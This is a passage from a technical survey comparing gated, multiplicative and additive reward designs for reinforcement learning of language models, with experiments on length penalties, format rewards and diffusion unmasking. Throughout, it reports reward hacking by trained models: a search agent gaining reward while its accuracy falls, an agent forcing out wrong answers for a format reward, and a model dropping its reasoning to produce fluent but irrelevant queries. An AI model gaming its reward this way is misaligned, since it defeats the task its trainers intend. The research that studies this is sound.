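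Setting the penalty to zero on failure, a mistake in other cases, is harmless here because α is below 1. For a correct response, the reward equals (1 − α) + α(1 − *f*), which is the hard gate with a primary reward of 1 − α, a brevity score of 1 − *f* and a weight of α. When correctness is pass-or-fail, a penalty that vanishes on failure is therefore equivalent to a hard gate with a smaller reward for being correct, provided that some of that reward is left. The choice of α still matters in practice. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, α = 0.1 shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 30% and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, while α = 0.4 lowered accuracy more than the other settings did.

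Arora and Zanette also prove that the policy with the highest expected reward answers every training prompt correctly. They assume that the model can represent any distribution over a finite list of responses to each prompt, and that each list contains a correct one. The result follows because moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one always raises the expected reward. But the same is true of an ungated sum in which speed is worth less than correctness, so the theorem is no reason to prefer a gate. The gate's advantage lies in what happens before training reaches that policy.

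In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used both kinds of reward on one model. They wanted to let users set the length of a model's reasoning by stating a number of tokens in the prompt. In the first stage, which lasted 700 steps, the reward was correctness minus 0.0003 for every token by which the response missed the requested length. This reward has no gate, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers it by 0.3 whether or not the answer is right. A wrong answer of exactly the requested length outscores a correct one that misses by more than about 3,300 tokens.

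In a second stage of 120 steps, they treated the number as a maximum for some prompts and multiplied correctness by a length score:

$$R = q \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here *n* is the response's length and "clip" keeps the score between 0 and 1. With the same α of 0.0003, a correct answer receives 0.5 at the target length, 1 if it is about 1,670 tokens shorter, and 0 if it is about 1,670 tokens longer. Wrong answers always receive 0. This gate gives a weaker guarantee, because the formula has no separate reward for correctness and a correct answer that is far too long therefore ties with a wrong one. Prompts that asked for an exact length kept the ungated reward in this stage, so the final model was trained with both gated and ungated rewards.

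Of these four designs, only Arora and Zanette's reward fully meets the definition of a hard gate. Aggarwal and Welleck's second-stage reward meets it except for ties. Both rewards multiply correctness by a secondary term, which works like a threshold rule when correctness is pass-or-fail but differently when quality is graded.

### From the guarantee to better training

The ordering proof is about scores, and a designer wants to know what the model will learn. Liu and colleagues claim that a gate forces the model to maximise the prioritised reward first. The formula does not support this, since the gate opens for each response separately. Speed begins to count as soon as one group contains two passing responses of different speeds, even if the model still fails on most other prompts. A more defensible argument is that a gate lets a model become faster without sacrificing quality, and this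 rests on four premises:

1. The quality measure tracks real quality. The guarantee covers only the measured *q*, and a response that fools the measure collects the auxiliary reward as well. At Llama 2's threshold of 0.15, 89% of the flagged responses in Meta's safety test set were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), a response passes if it agrees with the most common answer in its group, because the method uses no reference answers. Where the majority is wrong, this gate opens for the wrong responses.

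2. Enough responses pass. Arora and Zanette's proof needs a correct response to exist for each prompt, but training needs the model to sample one. When they drew eight solutions for each of 3,200 prompts and kept the shortest correct one, they obtained about 2,200 from their smaller model and 2,500 from the larger. This suggests that the smaller model produced no correct solution for roughly three prompts in ten. With pass-or-fail correctness, a gated reward teaches nothing on such prompts.

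3. The training algorithm preserves the priority that the reward expresses. Standardising can undo it. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* limits its auxiliary term to 0.05, while the answer reward differs by 2 between passing and failing responses. Yet when every response in a group passes, standardising largely cancels the small weight. Arora and Zanette saw accuracy fall sharply when they divided by the standard deviation, and left that step out.

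4. Quality differences above the bar matter little. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.7, a gated reward treats a drop from 0.95 to 0.72 as an acceptable price for speed. Pass-or-fail scoring makes the same assumption less visibly, since two correct proofs can differ in clarity or rigour while both receive a 1.

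## Multiplicative and smooth gates

A hard gate needs a threshold, and with graded quality a tiny difference in score at the threshold can change the total a great deal. The simplest gate without such a jump multiplies the two rewards:

$$R = q \cdot s$$

When correctness is pass-or-fail, the product works as a hard gate and gives the same advantages as one in the earlier group of eight responses. A correct response with *s* = 0 gets the same reward as a wrong one, as with Aggarwal and Welleck's second-stage reward. Keeping *s* above zero prevents this.

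### What the product still trades

With graded quality the product is no longer a hard gate. A response with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 gets 0.5, and so does a response with *q* = 1 and *s* = 0.5. In general, response *b* outscores response *a* when

$$\frac{s_b}{s_a} > \frac{q_a}{q_b}$$

so losing a tenth of the quality pays off if speed rises by more than a ninth.

An extra unit of speed adds *q* to the reward, which is very little for a poor response, so the product discourages fast, bad answers. But an extra unit of quality adds only *s*, so a slow response also gains little by improving. The product is symmetric in the two rewards, so neither has priority.

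A designer can restore some of quality's priority by keeping *s* between a floor *m* and 1. A response can then win only if its quality is more than *m* times its rival's. With a floor of 0.8, speed can make up for a quality loss of at most 20%. The designer can also raise quality to a power. Under *q*³ · *s*, a response with 10% lower quality needs a 37% higher *s* to match its rival, and a response with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 gets 0.125 instead of 0.5.

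The product also requires nonnegative scores, and raw scores from a reward model are often negative. Multiplying a score of −2 by a speed of 0.9 gives −1.8, while multiplying it by a speed of 0.1 gives −0.2, so the slower of two equally bad responses would get the higher reward.

### When the auxiliary reward is speed itself

Most language models generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked positions, and at each step it predicts all of them and fills in some. Filling in many positions at once saves steps but tends to cause mistakes, because the model chooses each token without taking into account the others it is filling in at the same step.

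Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small network to decide which positions to fill at each step. The language model itself, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, stayed unchanged. The network has a single layer and is less than 0.01% of the model's size. Its main input is the model's confidence in its best guess for each position. It trained on about 15,000 mathematics problems from two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH, with the reward

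$$R = q\left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *q* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of steps used, *T* is the maximum, and α sets how much speed matters. For comparison, they trained a second network on the additive reward *q* − α*n*/*T*, with α = 1 in both cases.

The total reward rose in both runs, but under the additive reward the network learned to fill in everything at once, and the number of steps fell to the minimum possible on every input. Jazbec and colleagues describe the result as very fast but often wrong. The multiplicative reward did not lead to this collapse. Their plots for this comparison include reward and steps but not accuracy, so they show the collapse but not how much accuracy was lost.

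They attribute this to the sign of the advantage. An untrained network gets almost everything wrong, so early groups often contain no correct answer. Suppose two wrong responses use 20% and 60% of the allowed steps. Their additive rewards are −0.2 and −0.6, and subtracting the mean gives the shorter response an advantage of +0.2. With the multiplicative reward, both rewards are 0, and so are both advantages. In a group with some correct answers, the multiplicative reward never gives a wrong response a positive advantage.

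At α = 1, the additive reward ranked every correct response above every wrong one, since correct responses score between 0 and 1 and wrong ones score below 0, but training still collapsed. The collapsed network may not have found the best policy for this reward. A policy that solved 80% of the problems in 30% of the steps would average 0.5, more than one that answers instantly and is right less than half the time. This supports the view that a gate helps mainly by keeping speed from affecting how wrong responses rank against each other early in training, and less by ensuring that correct responses score above wrong ones.

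The set-up was unusually prone to this failure because the network started from scratch and trained without a KL penalty. A language model in fine-tuning can usually solve some of its prompts at the start. One comparison at one value of α also gives little evidence of how often a sum fails in this way.

Networks trained with a higher α were faster but less accurate on test problems, even though the multiplicative reward was zero for wrong answers. The average reward is the pass rate times the mean speed score of the correct responses. A network that is right half the time with a mean speed score of 0.9 therefore averages 0.45, while one that is right 80% of the time with a mean score of 0.5 averages only 0.40. Adding a separate reward of 1 for each correct answer would reverse this order, with averages of 0.95 and 1.20.

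The exponent was also hard to tune. A correct response that uses half the allowed steps receives 0.5 at α = 1, 0.125 at α = 3 and about 0.001 at α = 10. Training became unstable at α = 10, but successful runs produced a network that needed only about 10 steps and was more accurate at that speed than Fast-dLLM, which fills in every position whose confidence exceeds a threshold. At α = 3 the network behaved almost exactly as at α = 1, and values from 4 upwards produced networks close to either the α = 3 or the α = 10 network, with none in between. Jazbec and colleagues got smoother control by scaling the probabilities of a trained network. This reached 20% accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems at about 25 steps, compared with 10% for Fast-dLLM.

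### A gate that opens with partial credit

Verma used a smooth gate to repair the search agent whose accuracy had fallen while its training score looked healthy. Correctness there was an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The new reward was

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot b, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

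where *b* is the weighted sum of the grounding reward and the three behaviour penalties. The gate F1 · σ(F1) takes these values:

| F1 | Gate | Share of its value at F1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 100% |

The sigmoid σ rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 as its input goes from 0 to 1, so the gate is close to plain multiplication by F1. The gate also opens for some wrong answers. "Paris, Texas" has an F1 of 0.5 when the reference is "Paris, France", so it receives 43% of the behaviour reward that a perfect answer would.

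Verma gives several reasons for avoiding a hard gate. One is that a smooth reward is differentiable, but GRPO does not need a differentiable reward. It differentiates the token probabilities and uses the reward only as a number, which is why it can train on unit tests. Another is that a hard gate gives no signal to an answer that is almost right. In this formula, such an answer would still receive its F1 from the first term even with a hard gate, so the smooth gate adds only some credit for good search behaviour. The most convincing reason is that a jump in the reward makes updates erratic for answers near the threshold, since one word more or less can open or close the gate.

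With the new reward, Verma reports, the agent stopped gaining reward by getting worse at the task. Three other runs changed the structure of the reward:

- With F1 alone, the agent made large numbers of useless searches and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600.
- With the ungated sum, as mentioned earlier, training survived but did worse.
- With a constant in place of the gate, the result was the worst of these structural changes.

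A constant gate is equivalent to an ungated sum with different weights, so two of the three runs compare the gate with a sum. In the first run, the agent did badly without the behaviour terms, which shows that they were useful as well as dangerous. Verma concludes that the gate improves what the agent learns but is not what prevents training from collapsing.

How much accuracy the gate added is unclear. The best version of the agent also used a separate method to keep its responses varied. Two evaluations of that version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

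### Rescaling quality by relative length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply quality by a factor that falls with length. Their method, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), uses

$$R = q \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where ℓ is the length of the response and ℓ̄ is the mean length in its group. At α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its quality score, one half as long keeps 86% and one twice as long keeps 60%. Halving an average response therefore pays off as long as quality falls by less than about 12%.

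To show why this differs from a sum, Li and colleagues split the product's distance from its mean into three parts. If *s* is the length factor, μ stands for a group mean and Cov for the covariance,

$$qs - \mu_{qs} = q\,(s - \mu_s) + \mu_s\,(q - \mu_q) - \mathrm{Cov}(q, s)$$

The first part is the effect of being shorter than average, multiplied by the response's own quality. In a sum, the same difference has a fixed weight, however bad the response is. In the experiments, the additive version shortened responses rapidly and lowered the task reward at every weight tested, while the task reward kept rising under the product.

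The next table gives scores and mean response lengths for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and code, and for an 8-billion-parameter chat model on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a judge model compares responses.

| Test | Before training | GRPO on quality alone | With the length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213 tokens) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
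| LiveCodeBench | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

Scores stayed level or rose in three of the four rows and fell slightly on code. Correctness in mathematics is either 0 or 1, which makes the product a hard gate, so the mathematics results are not evidence for smooth gating.

Li and colleagues' comparison with Arora and Zanette's reward, which is also a hard gate, suggests that the form of the length term matters a great deal. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.2 scored 60.5 on MATH500, compared with 88.7 for Li and colleagues' method and 87.2 for plain GRPO. On the harder AIME problems, it did no worse than plain GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute the low MATH500 score to the division by the standard deviation of the lengths. On easy prompts, all correct responses have nearly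 the same length, so a few extra tokens can reduce the reward as much as thousands of extra tokens on a hard prompt, and the model learns to make its answers to easy prompts too short. Part of the drop may instead come from standard GRPO, which Li and colleagues used in their experiments. It also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, a step Arora and Zanette had dropped because it hurt accuracy.

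The strength of the penalty, α, also needs tuning. At α = 1, responses became much shorter but accuracy improved little over the starting model. Li and colleagues therefore choose the largest α at which a response with the best quality in its group and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and code, but only 0.00133 for chat. At the chat value, halving the length of an average response raises its reward by less than 0.1%, so length matters mainly between responses of nearly equal quality. Responses were still only about half as long as those GRPO produced, perhaps because standardising magnifies small differences once the quality scores in a group are close together.

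Only the chat experiments compare a smooth gate with thresholds on a graded score. Li and colleagues turned their length factor into a penalty, applied it only to responses whose quality exceeded a threshold, and tried several thresholds. Every threshold led to lower task reward than plain GRPO and to shorter responses than the untrained model's. Li and colleagues attribute this to the jump in the reward at the threshold.

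But their threshold rule sets the penalty to zero when a response fails, so a response just above the threshold receives less than one just below it. With the penalty used for chat, this reverses the order only among responses of nearly equal quality, but those are also the only responses whose order such a small penalty can affect. The experiment is therefore a good argument against that rule, but it does not show how a gate that gives failing responses the minimum would have performed.

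### Several factors at once

A product of many factors can lose information, because a single zero wipes out everything else. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, tried to avoid this in a reward for well-organised reasoning. A wrong answer receives 0. For a correct answer, a judge model divides the reasoning into *N* steps and labels each one as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is

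$$R = u \cdot \prod_{k}(1 - \lambda_k r_k)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\ln(N+1)}$$

where *u* is the share of useful steps, *rₖ* is the share with each of the other four labels, and λₖ is the severity of that label. If *u* is 0.6, two other labels take 0.2 each and both severities are 0.5, the middle factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Every λₖ is below 1, so no penalty factor can reach zero. If one did, a correct response would earn the same reward as a wrong one, and the model could gain nothing by improving on the other criteria. Keeping λₖ below 1 makes little difference in this formula, however, because even with λₖ = 1, a penalty factor would be zero only if every step had that label, and then the useful share *u* would already be zero. Since *u* itself can reach zero, a correct answer in which the judge finds no useful step still earns no reward.

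Because a gated reward teaches little where the model never succeeds, Liu, Xu and colleagues first trained the model with partial credit for sub-questions of hard problems. Most of the gain in accuracy came from this first stage. With training problems from a collection called DAPO-Math, GRPO on final answers alone reached an average of 55.8% over four tests, the first stage reached 65.9%, and the gated second stage raised this to 66.4% while shortening responses by 16%. They then removed one factor at a time from the second stage:

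| Second-stage reward | Average accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| full formula | 66.35% | 5,815 |
| without the useful share | 58.81% | 4,281 |
| without the penalties | 60.86% | 5,328 |
| without the length factor | 63.33% | 7,882 |

All three reduced versions ended below the 65.9% accuracy at which the second stage began, although none of them rewarded wrong answers. A correctness gate is therefore not enough to preserve accuracy. When the useful share is removed, a model can get a higher reward simply by writing fewer steps, and accuracy fell by seven points. Two of the four tests are AIME exams of 30 problems each, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a seven-point drop is hard to attribute to chance. These ablations remove factors from the product and do not compare it with a sum.

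Taking the minimum is stricter than multiplying. Kuaishou GameMind Lab (2026), in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, used it to train models that play characters in a game:

$$R = \min(r_{\text{format}},\, r_{\text{length}},\, r_{\text{diversity}})$$

Each of the three rewards is 0 or 1. The format must follow the rules for marking actions, the spoken text must have between 1 and 100 characters, and no sentence may be too similar to one the character has used before. The lab calls this a "no-shortcut" mechanism, because a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a low score on another. Because every score is 0 or 1, taking the minimum gives the same result as multiplying the scores.

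The minimum and the product differ when the scores are graded. A response that scores 0.7 on both measures gets 0.7 from the minimum and 0.49 from the product. Under the minimum, only the lowest score counts, so a response with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3 can raise its reward only by becoming faster. The minimum suits several equally important requirements, but it is a poor way to prioritize quality.

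The larger model's length score rose from 77 to 100 during this training, and its diversity score from 88 to 98, on dialogues with characters from the game's own world. Its score for consistency with earlier events in the conversation, which was not rewarded, fell from 75 to 69. That score varied by 14 points between evaluation runs, and the smaller model's consistency score rose from 56 to 61, so the fall may be due to chance. The before-and-after scores cannot show whether summing the same three rewards would have worked as well.

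### When to prefer a smooth gate

A smooth gate suits a graded, noisy quality score with no natural pass mark. In an earlier example with a threshold of 0.7, a judge's error of 0.01 raised a response's total from 0.69 to 1.15. If quality is instead multiplied by a speed score of 0.9, the same error raises the product from 0.621 to 0.630. A smooth gate also gives the auxiliary reward some influence when hardly any responses would clear a high threshold. This helps if the designer wants good habits to form early, but hurts if those habits are easier to learn than the task.

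In exchange, the designer gives up the guarantee that no response below the threshold can outscore one above it. A floor on the auxiliary factor limits how much quality a single response can lose and still win, but that limit may not hold over a whole run. Under Li and colleagues' formula at α = 0.33, a response half the average length can win with 12% lower quality. Once the model adopts that length, the group average falls, and another halving can offset a further 12% loss. A fixed threshold does not shift as the model changes, and neither does a speed score measured on a fixed scale.

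A smooth gate adds little when a reliable pass-or-fail check exists, because the product then behaves like a hard gate. A designer can also combine the two, as Liu, Xu and colleagues did, by using a hard gate for the verified answer and smooth factors for qualities that only a judge can grade.

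## Experiments with and without a gate

A fair test of a gate involves training the same model twice on the same data and changing only whether the secondary reward depends on the main one. Few researchers have run such a test. Jazbec and colleagues, using a speed reward, and Li and colleagues, using a length factor, compared multiplying the main and secondary rewards with adding them. Three other teams compared training with and without a threshold, in mathematics, shopping queries and medical search. All three report that the gate helped, but the strength of their evidence varies widely. The next section covers Leng and colleagues' contrary results.

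### Standardising each reward separately

The mathematics experiment comes from Liu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, who varied the training algorithm as well as the gate. GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the total. Their own algorithm, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group first and adds the results:

$$A_i = \frac{q_i - \mathrm{mean}(q)}{\mathrm{std}(q)} + w\,\frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

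The last step standardises these sums over the whole training batch. The advantages in each group already average zero, so this step only rescales them. It stops them from growing as the designer adds rewards, and without it some runs failed to converge.

GDPO preserves some, but not all, of the differences between responses that GRPO erases. In the earlier two-response example, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. But if two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, the two standardised rewards cancel exactly under equal weights and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these responses nonzero advantages, which is incorrect for equal weights.

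Separate standardisation does not give quality priority either. For example, a group of 16 responses might have 8 correct ones, one of which is the only response over the length limit. With equal weights, the plain sum gives this long correct response the same advantage as a short wrong one. GDPO gives it −2.78 and the short wrong response −0.72 (before the batch step), because nearly all responses meet the limit and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the one violation. In this group, the long correct response gets the higher advantage only if the length reward's weight is below about 0.48 times that of correctness.

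With a gate, a wrong answer has the lowest value of both rewards, so it has the lowest advantage in its group under GDPO as well, at any positive weight.

### A length limit in mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained on about 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. The correctness reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length reward was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for a longer one. With the gate, only correct responses could earn the length reward.

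Without the gate, training showed crowding-out. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both algorithms, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps. The GRPO model's AIME score fell from 29.8% before training to 23.1% at the end.

The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. With the gate, correctness fell only slightly at the start and then recovered. The next table gives the final accuracy on five tests when the two rewards had equal weights, with the percentage of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

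| Test | Untrained | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6 (26.0) | 94.1 (0.5) | 93.2 (2.7) | 93.9 (0.1) | 93.9 (1.4) |
| AIME | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.3 (29.2) | 53.1 (0.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |
| AMC | 82.9 (57.2) | 83.8 (0.6) | 82.9 (8.6) | 84.0 (0.3) | 85.9 (3.8) |
| Minerva | 49.8 (41.8) | 53.2 (0.2) | 53.2 (2.5) | 53.8 (0.1) | 53.4 (1.0) |
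| Olympiad Bench | 58.2 (60.6) | 60.2 (1.1) | 59.1 (10.3) | 59.7 (0.4) | 60.8 (6.2) |

Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy only on AIME. It made no difference on Minerva and lowered accuracy by about a point on each of the other three tests. Under GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME, AMC and Olympiad Bench, made no difference on MATH and lowered it by 0.4 points on Minerva. In every row, more responses exceeded the limit with the gate than without it.

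AIME is also the only test on which ungated training made the model less accurate. Before training, 86% of the model's AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens, compared with 26% on MATH, so a limit at that length conflicts with correctness far more on AIME. On the four other tests, ungated training made responses shorter and more accurate, so there was little harm for a gate to prevent.

Liu and colleagues also tried smaller weights on the length reward. These are the AIME results for the same model, in the same format:

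| Weight on length | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.3 (29.2) | 53.1 (0.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |
| 0.75 | 51.2 (2.5) | 55.5 (38.3) | 54.4 (1.5) | 56.0 (31.9) |
| 0.5 | 52.1 (2.3) | 56.5 (43.8) | 53.8 (0.8) | 57.7 (32.1) |
| 0.25 | 53.3 (4.9) | 56.8 (51.2) | 54.7 (3.9) | 57.7 (32.8) |

Without a gate, cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses were too long. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities when one reward is much easier than the other. Under GRPO, however, accuracy rose with each reduction in the weight, from 50.2% at a weight of 1 to 53.3% at 0.25. The gate reached the same 53.3% at a weight of 1, but 29.2% of its responses were too long, compared with 4.9% at a weight of 0.25 without the gate. For someone using GRPO with equal weights,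 lowering the weight would have been a better fix than adding the gate.

The gated model was more accurate than the ungated one in all eight pairs of runs. All eight ungated models ended below the untrained model's 55.4%, and seven of the eight gated models ended above it. Liu and colleagues report only one run per setting in mathematics, and AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain of 4.6 points amounts to fewer than one and a half problems. A single difference of that size would be weak evidence for the gate, but eight differences in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance variation between runs. However, all eight depend on the same 30 problems.

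It is less clear why the gated models did better. They also wrote more, and longer reasoning may have produced the extra correct answers. Averaged over the five tests, at least 4.9% of the gated models' responses exceeded the limit, compared with at most 2.1% for the ungated models. A fair comparison would need an ungated run with a weight well below 0.25, so that both models wrote responses of about the same length. Without one, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding brevity only in correct answers and how much came from weaker pressure to be brief.

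Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose responses all have the same reward, so the gated and ungated runs also trained on different groups. Dynamic sampling removes a group with no correct answer from a gated run but keeps it in an ungated run if some of its responses are short and others long.

At a weight of 1, the gated GDPO model exceeded the length limit on AIME less than half as often as the gated GRPO model, probably because GDPO standardises each reward separately. If half of a group of 16 responses are correct and only two of those are short enough, a plain sum adds as much to a correct response for being short as for being correct. Under GDPO, being short adds one and a half times as much as being correct does, because the rarer reward has the smaller standard deviation. The gate makes the length reward rare on hard problems, and GDPO partly compensates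 for that.

In their code experiment, which used the gated length reward described earlier, Liu and colleagues also tried a second auxiliary reward, with no gate, for programs that ran without an error, whether or not their output was correct. Under GDPO, adding this reward reduced the share of faulty programs on all four test collections, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one, but it also lowered the share of tests passed on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Under GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three collections and fell on one. Because the losses are small and the results differ between the two algorithms, this is at most weak evidence of crowding-out. Liu and colleagues did not try a gate on the new reward.

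### A penalty on reasoning length

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile Team, 2026) uses a graded quality score instead of the pass-or-fail correctness used in mathematics. The team trained a model for the shopping site Taobao to predict what a customer will search for next, based on recent clicks, searches and purchases. The model writes a short rationale followed by one search query. Several queries may suit the same customer, so a program cannot determine which one is right. The quality score *Q*, between 0 and 1, combines agreement with the query the customer actually entered, support from the recorded behaviour, and ratings by a judge model, Qwen3-14B.

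A response qualifies if *Q* exceeds a threshold and the output passes a set of fixed checks, such as containing exactly one query. The judge's input does not show how long the rationale was. Length affects the reward only if a group contains at least two qualified responses whose lengths differ noticeably. If no response in a group qualifies, the reward depends only on quality.

The penalty on length is one-sided. For a qualified response with *L* tokens of reasoning and a budget of *B* tokens, the cost is

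$$C = \frac{\max(0,\; L - B)}{B}$$

up to a cap. With a budget of 20 tokens, a rationale of 30 tokens costs 0.5, while rationales of 20 tokens and 5 tokens both cost nothing. The model therefore gains nothing by cutting its reasoning below the budget. The simplest version uses one fixed budget. In later versions the budget for each input is a low quantile of the lengths of its qualified responses, so that inputs which need more reasoning get a larger budget.

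In the full design, a qualified response receives

$$R = Q\,e^{-\lambda C}$$

The coefficient λ increases during training when qualified responses exceed their budgets by too much, and decreases when they stay close to budget. Rank protection further limits the length penalty. Suppose one response has *Q* = 0.80 and a cost of 0.5, and another has *Q* = 0.75 and no cost. At λ = 0.2, the first scores 0.72 and falls behind the second. If the difference in quality counts as clear, the rule lowers λ for that group, here to below about 0.13, so that the better response stays ahead. If the rule cannot preserve the order, it scores the group on quality alone.

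A response that falls below the quality threshold receives its quality score *Q* as its reward, with no penalty. Because only passing responses are penalized, the penalty can push a passing response's reward below a failing one's. To prevent this, the full design sets a minimum reward for every passing response. If that minimum is at least as high as the quality threshold, no failing response can outscore a passing one.

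The team trained six versions from the same starting model and compared them at the same final step:

| Version | Quality (%) | Hard failures (%) | Responses with written reasoning (%) | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0: starting model | 65.5 | 8.5 | 92.0 | 52 |
| A1: quality reward only | 73.2 | 3.6 | 97.0 | 62 |
| A2: length penalty, no gate | 64.8 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A3: gate and fixed budget | 74.0 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 42 |
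| A4: budget for each input | 75.2 | 2.7 | 97.0 | 24 |
| A5: adjustable λ | 75.7 | 2.6 | 97.6 | 20 |
| A6: full design | 78.6 | 1.6 | 98.5 | 14 |

Partway through training with the ungated penalty, quality was 72.8% with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. The quality reward alone achieved similar quality with a median of 62 tokens. Further training with the penalty removed almost all the reasoning, and quality fell to 64.8%.

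The model was producing fluent search queries that had little to do with the customer. The judge's rating for how well the query fitted the customer's behaviour fell from 0.63 to 0.39, while its rating for expression rose from 0.71 to 0.81. The overall score understates the damage, since it ended only 0.7 points below that of the starting model.

With the gate and a fixed budget, quality was slightly higher than with no length penalty, and the median rationale was a third shorter. This version added the gate and the one-sided budget together, so the experiment cannot support the RecGPT-Mobile Team's conclusion that the gate is the essential safeguard. The ungated run collapsed by cutting rationales to nothing, and a budget alone would remove the reward for cutting them below the budgeted length. The team did not train a version with a budget and no gate, so the 9.2-point recovery can only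 be attributed to the two changes together.

Each later version builds on the one before it, so the gain from a separate budget for each input, for instance, was measured with the gate in place and might be different without it. The last step again combines several changes, switching from subtracting the penalty to multiplying and adding rank protection. It brought the largest improvement after the gate, 2.9 points, but the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

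Another weakness is that the team kept one evaluator fixed throughout, and it appears to have graded the final models as well as deciding which responses qualified during training. This hardly affects the evidence for the collapse, because the ungated model did badly even on a score it was trained to raise. The improvement from 74.0% to 78.6% is more doubtful, since a model can learn the evaluator's preferences without writing better queries. The decline in hard failures offers some separate support because fixed rules detect them, but training also penalised those failures directly.

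The team describes a human audit and a method for computing confidence intervals, but reports no audit results or confidence intervals for these versions, and no repeated runs. The half-point difference between A4 and A5 could easily be noise, but the gap of more than nine points between the ungated penalty and the gated version is much less likely to be.

### A format reward for wrong answers

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on a format reward in *QuarkMedSearch*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter agent to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese by searching the web. A question can take dozens of searches and page visits, and the agent must answer before it fills its 128,000-token context window.

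At first, Lin and colleagues paid the format reward whether or not the answer was correct. The format score rose steadily during training, but the correctness score went up and down without a clear trend. They explain that the model learned to force out some answer before the limit, even a wrong one, to collect the format reward. They then made the reward conditional on correctness:

$$R = q\,(0.8 + 0.2 f)$$

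Here *q* is 1 for a correct answer, *f* is 1 for correct format, and each is otherwise 0. A correct answer in the wrong format still receives 0.8, and a wrong answer receives 0. This is a hard gate, but unlike a plain product, it does not give a correct answer in the wrong format the same reward as a wrong answer. Correctness and format improved together in the run with this reward.

The gated training stage raised the agent's accuracy on a set of 140 medical questions from 52.2% to 55.7%, a gain of about five questions. On a general test of web browsing in Chinese, the agent finished within its limits on 72.5% of questions, up from 67.6%, even though it earned nothing in training for finishing with a wrong answer.

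These figures compare the agent before and after gated training. Lin and colleagues compare the two rewards only with training curves. They report no test score for the ungated run, and they describe the weight of its format reward as small without giving the exact value. They also removed questions that were too easy or too hard before training, which suits a gate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the gated reward would work on harder questions.

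Lin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning will always exploit the weakest part of a reward, and that strict gating is therefore necessary. DeepSeek-AI's large training run is a counterexample, since accuracy rose steeply alongside an ungated format reward of equal weight. A plausible explanation is that an ungated format reward is dangerous when the easiest way to earn it interferes with the main task. Putting tags around its reasoning takes a model a few tokens and leaves the reasoning unchanged, but an agent that must finish before a limit may have to stop searching before it has found the answer.

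### A gate set by majority vote

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* compares gated secondary rewards with no secondary reward. The comparison shows whether a gated reward is worth adding, but it cannot show what the gate contributes, because none of the main training runs uses the secondary reward without a gate.

The experiment trained two small models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. A response passed the gate if its answer matched the majority answer. The reward for passing responses could then be raised or lowered slightly according to one of two secondary scores, both computed from the model's token probabilities. One score was higher for confident predictions, and the other was higher for responses whose uncertainty varied over the whole text but changed smoothly from one part to the next. For the smaller model, a control run used random scores instead.

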